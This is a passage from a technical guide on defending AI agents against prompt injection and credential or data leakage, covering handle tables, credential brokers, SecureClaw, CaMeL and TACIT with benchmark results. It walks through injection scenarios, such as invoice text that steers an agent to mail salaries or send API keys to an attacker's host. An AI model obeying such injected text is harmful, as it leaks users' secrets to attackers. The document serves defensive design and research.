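The host can handle web links in a similar way. When the clerk's message contains an address, the host stores it in the table and gives the model a handle such as `link-1`. It can do the same for search results and links in the invoice, recording where each address came from. The fetch tool then accepts only link handles. Using the recorded sources, the host can let the agent open links from the clerk's message but refuse those from the invoice.

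## Keeping credentials and protected data behind the handle

A handle can stand for a value as well as for a folder or a link. Suppose the office agent also has to enter each invoice in an online accounting service, which accepts only requests that carry the company's API key. The model doesn't need to read the key. It can write a placeholder where the key belongs:

```
POST https://api.accounts.example/invoices
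Authorization: Bearer {ACCOUNTS_KEY}
```

A trusted component outside the model replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves, so the accounting service receives an ordinary request. The same substitution works for an email address or a whole document. If injected text makes the model reveal everything in its context, the attacker gets the placeholder instead of the protected data.

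The lookup is the same as in a handle table, but the timing matters more. If the host inserts the key early, the key may end up in a command line, a log or a tool result before the request goes out.

### Where the trusted component has to run

Many agents run shell commands in a sandbox, which is isolated from the rest of the machine. If the host puts the key in an environment variable there, the model can print it into the context with one command. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep other companies' credentials outside the sandbox and to route requests through a broker, which adds the credentials to approved ones. Fetching the key from a secrets manager doesn't help if the host then copies it into the sandbox.

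AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a weaker arrangement. One of its two layers of protection is a set of written instructions for the agent to use references in place of secrets and to run its commands through a wrapper script that resolves those references. AWS calls the arrangement "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary", saying that it prevents the most common kind of leak but can't block every bypass.

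A system can also work without a placeholder. In Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), code in the sandbox sends a request without a credential, and a handler outside the sandbox adds the credential before forwarding the request. The model has nothing to copy or misplace. But if the office has two accounts with the same service, the host needs some other way to tell which account a request is for.

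### CapSeal's broker

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, keep credentials in a local broker, a separate program that makes the request on the agent's behalf. For the accounting service, the exchange would work like this:

1. The agent registers. The broker ties the session to the process identity that the operating system reports, so the agent can't claim to be another program.
2. The agent asks for a capability to send POST requests to `/invoices` at `api.accounts.example` with the accounting key. A policy engine allows this, denies it or requires further approval.
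3. The broker returns a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.
4. The agent submits the handle with the content of the request. It adds a sequence number, a one-time random value and a timestamp, which let the broker reject a replayed message.
5. The broker checks the request, adds the key, sends the request and removes credentials from the response.

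The broker is, by design, more restrictive than a general proxy. It checks the method, host, path, headers and size of each web request, and checks the body against a schema of permitted fields and their types. It also rejects any authorization header the agent supplies.

For SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on remote machines, developers often give a program access to a socket that signs logins with a private key. The program can't read the key, but it can log in to any machine that accepts the key. CapSeal's broker instead runs the remote command itself, and only if the command fits an approved template.

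The agent proposes the limits on its own capability, so the policy has to be strict. If the policy allowed any host, injected text could get the agent to request a capability for the attacker's server.

Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal with scripted prompts in six scenarios, three for web requests and three for SSH. In each set, one prompt asked for legitimate work, one asked the agent to reveal the credential, and one tried to use the credential outside its permitted scope. The web API key leaked in every trial with two baselines that gave the agent the credential directly. It never leaked with CapSeal, as expected from a design in which the agent has no key to reveal.

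In the other security tests, no system, including the baselines, leaked the SSH credential or made an unauthorized request, so the evaluation doesn't show whether CapSeal's checks on hosts, paths and commands stop attacks. All systems completed all the legitimate work, and the broker added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

### Daytona and OpenClaw

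Several products now insert keys at the edge of the sandbox. Daytona's *Secrets* describes how the company does this for its sandboxes. The customer stores a key with Daytona, which sets an environment variable in the sandbox to a random placeholder. Programs read the variable as usual, so existing code needs no changes. A proxy inspects outgoing HTTPS requests. If a header contains the placeholder, the proxy replaces it with the key when the destination is on the key's list of hosts, and otherwise forwards it unchanged.

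The placeholder stays the same when the customer replaces the key, and running sandboxes use the new key within 30 seconds. If the customer doesn't list the allowed hosts, the proxy defaults to inserting the key for every host, including an attacker's. This default is risky, so an auditor should look for keys without a host list.

*Shared secret store and egress proxy* documents a similar proxy in OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own machines. The proxy is off by default. Its placeholder contains the encrypted secret, and the proxy checks the destination before decrypting it. The proxy never sends a secret that has no listed host. Each placeholder belongs to one agent run and stops working when that run ends. A program in the run can bypass the proxy, but then it sends only the placeholder, which the receiving service rejects.

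OpenClaw stores the secrets themselves unencrypted in a database file that only its own account can read. If the agent's commands run under that account, they could read the file unless something else isolates them. Another risk is that when the proxy refuses a host, its error message includes the exact command that would allow that host. If the agent can run that command, injected text can get it to add the attacker's host to the proxy's allowlist for later runs. The model must be unable to change the allowlist, just as it must be unable to change a handle table.

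These products protect keys, but an agent can still leak any data it can read. In the office, an agent could email out the salaries without ever seeing the accounting key. Deno's *Security*, which documents another sandbox, states that secrets go only to approved hosts but other outbound traffic is unrestricted by default. Gondolin runs agents' code in virtual machines, and its *Secrets Handling* documentation advises developers to assume that the code can upload anything it can read to any allowed host.

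### SecureClaw

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) also puts documents behind handles. It assumes the attacker may control the whole agent, and surrounds the agent with four trusted components: a gateway for reading, a data store, a policy engine and an executor for actions.

When a tool returns protected data, the gateway puts the value in the data store and gives the agent a reference ID, which it can compute like this:

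```
reference_id = HMAC-SHA256(handle_key, nonce || session || object)
```

The nonce is a value used only once, and the double bars join the three pieces. Without the handle key, the agent can't compute an ID for data it hasn't received. The ID is neither an encrypted copy of the value nor a hash of it. A plain hash could expose a short secret such as a salary, because someone could hash every plausible salary and look for a match.

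The store records who may use each ID, in which session, and until when, along with the permitted object version and external destinations. An attacker who finds the ID in an old transcript therefore can't exchange it for the document.

#### The planning summary

An agent that sees only an ID can't tell how much an invoice is for or when it is due. The gateway therefore adds a short summary, such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". Fixed rules produce this summary, since injected text could mislead a language model that wrote it. The rules do four things:

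- They keep at most eight fields or items from each record or list.
- They cut each piece of text after 512 characters.
- They replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens.
- They remove certain suspicious markers and tags.

Ma and Schmid treat the summary as declassification, the deliberate release of part of a protected value. Both the model and an attacker who controls it can use what is in the summary.

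#### Approval of the exact request

Suppose the model wants to mail the invoice to the finance manager. SecureClaw separates the proposal from the action:

1. The model proposes the action and its arguments, including the invoice's reference ID. The gateway adds the caller and the session from its own records.
2. The gateway writes out every field that affects the result in a fixed format, including the recipient, the channel and the invoice's version. It computes an HMAC over this text with a key that the agent doesn't have.
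3. The policy engine allows or denies the request and authenticates its decision together with the HMAC.
4. The executor, which is the only component that can call the mail service, recomputes the HMAC from the request it is about to carry out. It checks that the approval matches, is recent and hasn't been used before, and that the user has confirmed the request if the policy requires it.
5. The executor replaces the ID with the invoice and sends the mail.

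If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the HMAC no longer matches and the executor refuses. Including the version prevents someone from swapping the document between approval and sending.

After a refusal, the agent receives a fixed message with a general reason and a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for approval. On 50 tasks sampled from Agent Security Bench (ASB), these messages raised the share of completed tasks from 70 to 86 percent. On a sample of 30 tasks in the style of AgentLeak, a privacy-leak benchmark, the share rose from 40 to 66.7 percent. No attack succeeded in either sample.

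### SecureClaw's results

The main runs used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Unlike the AgentDojo tests, the ASB tests used direct injection, so they are less like the supplier's invoice case. AgentLeak checks whether private data appears in the final answer, in messages between agents or in their shared memory.

| Measure | No defense | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 31.48% | 0.64% (4 of 629) |
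| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 47.22% | 56.60% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | 70.10% | 60.82% |
| ASB: attacks that succeeded | 91.65% | 0% (0 of 2,000) |
| ASB: tasks completed under attack | 0.85% | 88.90% |
| AgentLeak: attacked scenarios with a leak | 93.95% | 3.23% (16 of 496) |

On AgentDojo's 97 tasks without an attack, SecureClaw lowered the number the agent completed from 68 to 59. The result with SecureClaw depends on trusted code that turns IDs back into the values the benchmark's tools and scoring expect. In a separate set of runs, removing that step lowered the number of completed tasks from 55 to 45. The delay is less of a concern, since a policy check took about 15 milliseconds in the simpler configuration.

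Ma and Schmid also ran adapted versions of two other defenses on the same AgentDojo tasks. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, allowed 24 of the 629 attacks and completed the same 59 ordinary tasks. CaMeL, which runs the model's plan through a special interpreter, allowed no attacks but completed only 29 ordinary tasks.

The ASB result doesn't depend on gpt-4o-mini. Four other models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, also had 0 successful attacks in 2,000 with SecureClaw. The researchers also tested three of them without a defense, and attacks succeeded 49.8 to 85.4 percent of the time. The evidence for other models on AgentLeak is limited to 50 cases with Claude Sonnet 4, and the AgentDojo figures all come from gpt-4o-mini.

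#### What the handles contribute

A policy on outgoing actions can't protect data that the agent has already read. Faramesh checks an agent's actions but leaves the data inside the agent. It stopped every ASB attack, although its agents completed only 3.7 percent of the tasks. On AgentLeak, its agents leaked data in 93.95 percent of scenarios, the same rate as with no defense.

Ma and Schmid then tested SecureClaw with parts switched off on 48 AgentLeak cases, 24 of which included an attack. The table gives the leaks among those 24.

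| Configuration | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Handles and executor checks | 0 | 0 |
| Handles only | 0 | 0 |
| Executor checks only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 6 | 1 |

Leaks appeared only without handles, which fits the design. But the counts are small, and the cases aren't typical of the benchmark. With neither control, data leaked into messages in 25 percent of these attacked cases, compared with 92.74 percent in the full undefended run. The table is therefore little help in estimating how large the effect would be elsewhere.

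The researchers tested the executor by bypassing the model and submitting manipulated requests directly. These included altered authentication codes, recipients changed after approval, approvals from other sessions, and expired or reused approvals. The executor denied all 25 manipulated requests and accepted all four legitimate ones. The tests covered only the approval of actions, not attempts to guess a reference ID or extract data through the gateway.

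### What still gets out

#### Content in the summary

Ma and Schmid measured the summary rules on 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place. In 35 pairs the two summaries also differed, so an attacker could have told the originals apart. The rules hid properly formatted email addresses, account numbers and web addresses, but they revealed changes to subject lines, text within the first 512 characters and the first eight items of a list.

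Under the same rules, a summary of the office's payroll file could include the first eight salaries. A tool that reads files in pieces might even reveal the whole file one summary at a time, since each read can release something new. If another program calculates the payslips, the payslip agent may need only the file's type and size, and the gateway can leave out everything else.

The summary can also carry injected text. The 512-character limit would probably cut off the attacker's paragraph near the bottom of the invoice, but the attacker can move it to the top. The gateway removes suspicious tags, but a plainly worded instruction contains none.

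#### Fields that nobody marked as protected

The gateway hides only data that its rules classify as sensitive. In one experiment, Ma and Schmid made it miss protected fields at random and counted the attacked AgentLeak scenarios in which a protected value appeared. This measure differs from the benchmark's own, so the counts can't be compared with the 16 leaks in the main run.

| Protected fields missed | Attacked scenarios with a leak |
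|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 496 |
| 5% | 44 of 496 |
| 10% | 65 of 496 |
| 20% | 85 of 496 |

The opposite mistake, marking harmless fields as protected, did little damage. When up to 20 percent of harmless fields were marked this way, nothing leaked and the agent still completed about 82 percent of tasks. A detector that used field names and context found 99.22 percent of the protected fields, but a task is safe only if the detector finds every protected field in it, which happened in 879 of 996 tasks. With a more cautious set of rules based on the data's schema, there were no leaks in 996 scenarios, and the agent completed 85.9 percent of tasks. An office should therefore protect any field it is unsure about.

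#### Secrets that come back in a reply

A service may send back what it receives. Developers use some websites because they return a request's headers, and ordinary services sometimes include these headers in error messages. If the accounting service did this, its reply would put the real key in the model's context.

Daytona's proxy searches replies for the secret and changes it back to the placeholder. If the proxy looks only for the exact value, it will miss a copy that the service encoded in base64. Gondolin doesn't substitute anything in replies, and OpenClaw warns that an allowed service can return the secret to the agent.

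OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for a tool that runs commands for a model, includes an example in which the model sends a placeholder to a website that returns request headers, and then reports what it sees. OpenAI says that real secrets never appear in the model's context, but the documentation doesn't explain how the tool handles a secret that a website sends back. A developer can test this by running the example with a dummy secret.

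Login services are harder to handle because they send back new secret tokens, which a proxy can't find by comparing the reply with the secrets it already stores. It has to locate the token by its field in the reply, store it and pass on a placeholder. Docker's agent sandboxes have an option to turn this masking off and send the real token response into the sandbox. According to Docker's documentation, this reduces isolation.

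### Checking the destination

Hiding the key from the model doesn't protect it if the trusted component sends it to any address the model writes. Suppose the injected paragraph in the invoice gives the attacker's address as the accounting service's new one. The model writes the correct placeholder next to that address, and the component acts as a confused deputy by inserting the real key and sending it to the attacker.

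The remedy is to store a list of permitted destinations with each secret and to check it before inserting anything:

```
def send_with_secrets(agent, request):
    if request.scheme != "https":
        return error("secrets require HTTPS")
    for placeholder in find_placeholders(request.headers):
        secret = secrets.get((agent, placeholder))
        if secret is None or request.host not in secret.allowed_hosts:
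            return error("secret not allowed for this host")
        request.headers.replace(placeholder, secret.value)
    return send(request, follow_redirects=False)
```

A person has to write the list, because injected text could influence one that the model wrote. `request.host` must be the server the component actually connects to, since a program in the sandbox can put any name in the Host header. The component should also not follow redirects automatically. Otherwise a permitted service could redirect the request and the key to a server that isn't on the list.

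Daytona and Gondolin accept wildcard patterns such as `*.example.com`, which are unsafe if the domain's customers can create their own subdomains. OpenClaw accepts only exact names, but warns that an attacker who tampers with the domain name system could still direct a permitted name to another machine. CapSeal's SSH broker guards against this by comparing the remote machine's public key with one fixed in the capability.

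A proxy can leak a secret even if it sends it only to permitted hosts. OpenClaw's proxy inserts secrets in the body of a request as well as in its headers. If suppliers can read comments in the accounting service, injected text could make the model write the placeholder in a comment. The proxy would then replace the placeholder with the real key, and suppliers could read it. Daytona inserts secrets only in headers, which largely avoids this problem but doesn't work with services that expect the key in the body.

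For mail, the check has to cover the recipient as well as the host, because messages to the finance manager and to the attacker leave through the same server. SecureClaw includes the recipient in each approval, yet three of the four successful AgentDojo attacks involved a recipient or other target that the attacker had chosen, or context missing from the check. The executor sent exactly what the policy had approved, but the policy was too general. The office could set a narrower rule for payslips, so that the executor resolves each payslip's reference only in a message to the address of the employee it belongs to.

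## Writing handles that a model can copy without error

A handle table is only useful if the model writes the right handle. Long random strings resist guessing, but they use more tokens and give the model more characters to get wrong. Short or meaningful names are easier to copy, but they are also easier for an attacker to guess and write into an invoice the model reads.

How much these aims conflict depends on what looks up the handle. If a server accepts a string from anyone, the string must be long and random, but with a handle table the designer can choose whichever format the model copies best.

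### How well models copy identifiers

Alexander says a handle can fail in a conversation if the model writes it slightly wrong or if the host drops it when summarizing a long context. He considers the second problem harder because models already pass along file paths, commit hashes and UUIDs, and "current models do this reliably", though he gives no measurements to support this.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or with numbers counting up from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks, though it gives no figures either. A developer on Hacker News (2026) reported switching to readable file names because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed to return a file's UUID exactly.

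Few measurements have been published. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale had Claude Haiku group 200 items by class, with 100 different class identifiers. Hale works at Boundary, which makes a language for programming model calls. The error totals combine misspelled identifiers, dropped identifiers and wrong counts.

| Identifiers in the prompt | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 errors | 68 errors |
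| Integers from the start | 7 errors | 5 errors |
| UUIDs that code replaced with integers | 5 errors | 6 errors |

With half as many items and identifiers, each of the three versions made only 2 to 4 errors. Opus 4, a larger model from 2025, was 80 percent accurate with UUIDs and 100 percent accurate with integers. Two runs are too few for a reliable error rate, and the totals don't separate copying errors from other errors. But the task was the same in every version, so the format of the identifiers probably explains most of the difference.

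Models do much better when there is only one string to copy. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models copied random strings of 30 to 3,000 letters almost perfectly, in 50 trials at each length. A UUID has only 36 characters, so Hale's errors may come mostly from confusing 100 similar strings with one another.

As a possible explanation, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that models copy partly by finding an earlier place in the text that matches the last few characters, then continuing from there. Repeated passages make this unreliable. In strings built by repeating a short block, copying accuracy fell as more of the repetitions stayed intact.

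The same mechanism could make a model confuse handles that begin alike. After writing `inv-2026-10-04`, a model could continue with either `17` or `71` if the context contains both invoices. This is an extrapolation, since neither study tested lists of similar identifiers, but making handles differ starting at their first random character has no downside. Version 7 UUIDs created at almost the same moment start with the same characters because they begin with a timestamp.

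### Length, tokens and bits

Hale counted 24 tokens for one UUID in OpenAI's tokenizer, or 1.5 characters per token. The token counts for the two middle formats below are estimates based on that ratio.

| Format | Characters | Tokens | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index from 1 to 50 | 1–2 | 1 | None if the host counts upward |
| Six lower-case letters and digits | 6 | About 4 | 31 |
| 22 base64 characters | 22 | About 15 | 128 (from 16 random bytes) |
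| Version 4 UUID | 36 | 24 | 122 |

The base64 string is shorter than the UUID and slightly more random, because a UUID uses only 16 different characters besides its hyphens and has a few fixed bits. A server that needs an unguessable string should therefore prefer base64 if a model has to copy it.

The number of tokens used for identifiers grows with the number of handles and model calls. A list of 50 UUIDs takes about 1,200 tokens, so over twenty model calls the host sends 24,000 tokens of identifiers, compared with 1,000 if it uses numbers. A model is also more likely to miscopy a longer string. If it got one token in 10,000 wrong, independently each time, it would miscopy about one UUID in 420.

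Some tool results don't need to include identifiers. In an example from Anthropic, a tool returns a Slack conversation in either a detailed form, which includes the identifiers needed for further calls, or a concise form, which omits them. The detailed form takes 206 tokens and the concise form takes 72.

Hale's replacement code is effectively a small handle table, built for accuracy rather than security. It collects the UUIDs, numbers them, and converts the numbers in the model's answer back to UUIDs. An agent's host shouldn't copy the code unchanged, because it restarts the numbering with each request and so reuses numbers within a run.

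### When a character is wrong

Suppose the agent is sending out payslips, and the host gives it a separate handle for each of 50 employees' salary files. If the handles are the numbers 1 to 50, about 68 percent of errors that change one digit select another employee's file, assuming that every wrong digit is equally likely and the host rejects leading zeros. The call then succeeds, and the agent sends one employee another's payslip.

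With random six-character handles, 49 of about 2.2 billion possible strings belong to the other files, so a random wrong string has about a 2 in 100 million chance of matching one. The chance is the same for a slip in a single character because the host drew each handle independently, so the host can detect almost every slip.

The chance that two of the 50 handles differ in only one character, like `k7f2` and `k7t2` in the earlier example, is still about 1 in 8,500. The host can rule this out by comparing each new handle with the existing ones and drawing again if it differs from any of them in fewer than three places. Miscopying one or two characters then can't turn one live handle into another.

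It is better for a miscopied handle to fail visibly than to silently match another valid handle, because agents often don't notice a wrong argument. In tests of older models, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents usually recovered after choosing the wrong tool, but tended to accept the result and continue after using a wrong parameter value.

For the same reason, the host shouldn't correct a wrong handle to the nearest live one. That could turn a harmless error back into a wrong choice.

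### Checksums, prefixes and descriptions

A designer who prefers numbers can add a check character. For example, the host could divide the number by 23 and turn the remainder into a letter, starting with A for 0. Handle 12 becomes `12M`. If the model writes `13M`, the host rejects it because 13 should end in N. This catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighboring digits.

But a model that invents the next handle in the series might also work out the letter. A host with a table can instead use random characters, as in `12-k7`, and store them with the entry. With two random characters, a wrong number passes only if the suffix stored for that number is the same, a 1 in 1,296 chance.

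A prefix such as `folder-` or `mail-` shows the model and the clerk what kind of resource a handle stands for. If the host numbers all resources in one series, it can also catch a wrong prefix, because `mail-3` doesn't exist when handle 3 is a folder.

None of this helps if the model copies the wrong handle perfectly. In a list of 50 salary files, it could take the handle from the line above the right one. A readable description beside each handle makes that less likely:

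```
file-k7f2x9    R. Okafor, October salary    read
file-m3w8qa    L. Brandt, October salary    read
```

The host can also require the model to repeat the description in important calls:

```
{"tool": "make_payslip",
 "arguments": {"salary_file": "file-k7f2x9",
               "employee": "R. Okafor"}}
```

If the name doesn't match the table entry, the host refuses the call. The handle alone determines which file the host opens, so the name can only cause a refusal. If the model copies both the handle and the name from the wrong line, they match and the check doesn't catch the mistake.

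As with pet names, outsiders shouldn't choose the descriptions. An attacker could name an uploaded file "approved payment details" and make the model more likely to select it.

Another option is to restrict the argument to a fixed list of values. In the manufacturing experiment in *The Semantic Training Gap*, a list of valid values completely stopped the model from inventing identifiers. But if the model provider enforces a list of handles while the model is writing, a slip that would have matched no handle must instead produce a live one, so the error goes undetected. Checking the handle after the model has written it avoids this.

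### Handles lost in summaries

Compaction replaces a long context with a summary. If the summary leaves out a handle, the model can no longer use the resource, even though the table entry still exists.

The instructions for writing a summary may affect what it preserves. OpenClaw's summary prompt has a section for exact identifiers. The prompt for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, mentions only "critical data, examples, or references", as quoted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

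*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt. An automated judge found no source for 3.4 percent of the 14,444 entries in the identifier section, compared with 67.7 percent of the entries for unfinished work. The judge was strict, so the true shares are probably lower. The study counted unsupported entries rather than missing ones, so it doesn't show how many handles the summaries lost.

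Losses can be severe. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) planted ten facts in a coding agent's context and let the host summarize it repeatedly. Of 108 summaries, 106 contained none of the facts and the other two contained all ten. In a second setup, the host reinserted the facts from an outside store after every summary, and the agent had all ten each time.

Long lists are especially hard to preserve in a summary. In *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 summarized 15,000 web addresses in about 14 kilobits, less than one bit per address. When it was then asked whether particular addresses had been on the list, its answers were close to random guesses. With the full list in its context, its error rate was 2 percent.

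A host with a handle table can use it to write the agent's current handles and descriptions back into the context after each compaction, so the summary doesn't need to preserve the handles. This also corrects a summary that attaches a handle to the wrong resource. Such mistakes matter because agents act on their summaries. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a specific summary entry.

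The table also preserves the permitted operations through compaction, which can drop rules that exist only as text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four frontier models and found that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two of the three after the tenth.

### Error messages

The host's reply to an invalid handle affects what the model tries next. Anthropic recommends specific errors that explain how to fix the call, rather than opaque codes. *The hallucinated tool argument that passed schema validation* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that a model that receives only "Order ORD-739241 not found" will probably assume it got the digits wrong and try another number.

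A better message gives the model something correct to copy:

```
def bad_handle(agent, handle, kind):
    if handle in retired[agent]:
        return "This handle no longer works."
    return ("Unknown handle. Copy one from this list:\n"
            + list_handles(agent, kind))
```

The list contains only the agent's own handles of the kind the argument accepts, so it gives the agent nothing the host hadn't already granted. If the invoice agent tries the payslip agent's handle, it gets the same message as for a handle that never existed. Likewise, an agent gets the message about retired handles only for handles it once held.

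A server that can't identify its callers must not return such a list, and should send the same fixed error for every invalid string.

The error message also shouldn't repeat the wrong handle. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models (up to 0.6 billion parameters) tended to repeat a failed call because its text was still in the context to copy. Larger models may be less prone to this. Where it happens, changing the error message isn't enough, because the context still contains the failed call. The host can remove that call from the context before the model retries, while keeping it in the log.

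The host should also limit the number of attempts. After three invalid handles in a row, for example, it could stop the run and ask the clerk which file the agent should use.

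## Letting the model write programs over references

A host can avoid much of this copying by having the model write a short program instead of one tool call at a time. An interpreter runs the program, after binding some of its variables to live references. For the clerk's request, it could supply `invoices` (the folder), `mail` (the mail sender), `finance_manager` (an address) and `extract` (a function that finds given fields in a document). The model then writes:

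```
invoice = invoices.read("supplier-0417.txt")
details = extract(invoice, amount=Money, due=Date)
mail.send(to=finance_manager,
          body=f"{details.amount}, due {details.due}")
```

The program's variables serve as a handle table. The model writes only names, and the interpreter holds the real references. If the program has no variable called `payroll`, calling `payroll.read("salaries.csv")` stops it with an error. Quoting the name also fails, because a string has no `read` function. As with the pet names in Endo Familiar, the names can be readable because they mean nothing elsewhere.

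A program also gives the model fewer chances to miscopy a handle. On payslip day, the agent could send all 50 payslips like this:

```
for employee in staff.list():
    payslip = make_payslip(employee.salary_file)
    mail.send(to=employee.address, body=payslip)
```

The model writes `employee.salary_file` once instead of copying 50 handles, and each payslip goes to the address in the same employee's record. The salaries don't have to enter the model's context.

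### What the language has to forbid

The protection fails if the program has another way to obtain a reference. Odersky and colleagues require "capability safety", which means that a program can't forge a capability or hide that it needs one. They also require "capability completeness", which means that every effect relevant to safety needs a capability, apart from those the system contains at runtime. Ordinary Python meets neither requirement. A language for agents needs at least these rules:

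- **No global access to files, the network or other programs.** Python's built-in `open` accepts any path, so it turns a string into a file.
- **No unsafe casts or reflection.** A cast tells the language to treat a value as a different type, and an unchecked one could turn a number into a reference. Reflection lets a program find code by its name, which again starts from a string.
- **Controlled imports.** A library can open files on the program's behalf, so the program may import only libraries that follow the same rules or that a person has reviewed.

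The functions the host supplies can break these rules too. If `mail.send` accepts an address as a string, the program can email anyone. Its `to` argument should accept only an address object that the interpreter supplied. `invoices.read` must reject a file name that points outside the folder.

A designer can also build a small language instead of restricting a large one. The plan language in *SPA* (2026) has six kinds of step, and only tool steps can affect anything outside the program. Another kind is a loop, which repeats the same steps for every item in a collection, so a plan can process a folder of invoices without specifying how many there are.

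### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the invoice

These rules limit which references a program can use, but not what it does with them. If the model reads the injected paragraph before it writes the payslip program, it may add a line that mails the salaries to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, has the model write the program first. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the procedure:

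1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no documents or tool results, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To get information out of an untrusted document, the program calls a second model, which has no tools and returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tracks which values each variable came from. Before each tool call, it checks this record against the policy for that tool.

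Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023. DeepMind found a flaw in it, which the third step addresses. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to mail a payment confirmation to the contact named in the invoice. Text injected into the invoice can't add a step to the program, but it can get the second model to return the attacker's address. In Willison's design, the program would send the confirmation there. CaMeL's interpreter, however, has recorded that the address came from the invoice. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the clerk to approve it.

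CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but its capabilities are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. Unlike capability references, they don't grant access to anything.

Fixing the program in advance helps even without tags. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a payment task whose plan contains a single payment command, so running it makes at most one payment. An ordinary agent with the same task paid twice, first the attacker and then the bill.

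The design can also keep data from the company that runs the planning model, since that model never receives the documents. The office could use a smaller model on its own machine to read them, because reading a document is easier than planning.

#### Results on AgentDojo

Odersky and colleagues reprint CaMeL's published results for two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Across 963 attacked runs per model, no attack succeeded with Gemini and one succeeded with o4-mini-high. The share of user tasks completed varied much more:

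| AgentDojo domain | Attacked runs | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 574 | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 105 | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 140 | 1.4% | 74.3% |

The travel figure of 1.4 percent is so far below the others that a technical fault seems more likely than a real weakness, but Odersky and colleagues reprint it without comment.

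In later comparisons, CaMeL stops attacks but completes fewer tasks. In the tests by Ma and Schmid, it completed 195 of 629 tasks under attack, compared with 356 for SecureClaw. Those tests used gpt-4o-mini, which may be less able than a stronger model to write a whole plan in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform with a current model.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defenses on five models with injected text that a program kept rewriting until it worked. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Rewording the injected text doesn't change where a value came from, so it can't get past a correct policy. By contrast, the same rewriting raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, from 0 to 28 percent on GPT-4o-mini.

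*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed fixed tool calls through a check modeled on CaMeL's. The check blocked all 20 attacks and allowed 15 of 20 legitimate tasks. With only 20 tried, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 16 percent.

### Tracked capabilities in Scala

CaMeL checks each call while the program runs, whereas TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, checks the program before it starts. TACIT is an MCP server that accepts Scala 3 programs and runs only those that compile.

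Capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. A function that writes a string to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, meaning it takes a string, returns nothing useful and uses `f`. The type `String -> Unit` describes a pure function, which uses no capabilities and so can't write, send or print anything.

TACIT uses pure functions to protect secret data. When a program reads a file from a folder that the host has designated as secret, it receives the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can't remove the wrapper. It can only apply a pure function to the contents, using `map`, and the result comes back wrapped. With the payroll, the compiler would respond like this:

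```
val salaries = readClassified("payroll/salaries.csv")

salaries.map(text => text.length)           // accepted
salaries.map(text => println(text))         // rejected: prints
salaries.map(text => outFile.write(text))   // rejected: uses outFile
```

If the program prints `salaries`, the clerk sees the contents on a separate channel, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. To summarize a secret report, for example, the program can pass the wrapped text to a second model that the office trusts and get back a wrapped summary.

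The compiler also stops programs from keeping a capability after it expires. The function `requestFileSystem` gives a block of code access to a directory until the block ends. In one test, an agent's program tried to return a list of files from such a block. The compiler rejected the program because each file in the list could still use the expired capability.

The agent's programs must use a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts and reflection, among other features. Library authors can exempt a module by marking it as safe, and the compiler accepts the mark without verifying it. An auditor should therefore review every module with this mark.

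`requestFileSystem` is an exception to the rule that a string can't become a reference, because the program passes it a directory path. Its signature doesn't limit which directory the program may name, although the wrapper still protects secret folders. In another example from the paper, the host avoids this by giving the program two fixed objects, a document database and one output file. The office could do the same with the invoice folder and the mail sender.

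#### The experiments

The researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 pieces of injected text, which made 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user tried to obtain the secrets directly or under a pretext. The researchers ran all 131 trials with and without the wrapper. The task figures cover only the 120 trials with legitimate tasks.

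| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapped | Trials without a leak, unwrapped | Tasks completed, wrapped | Tasks completed, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

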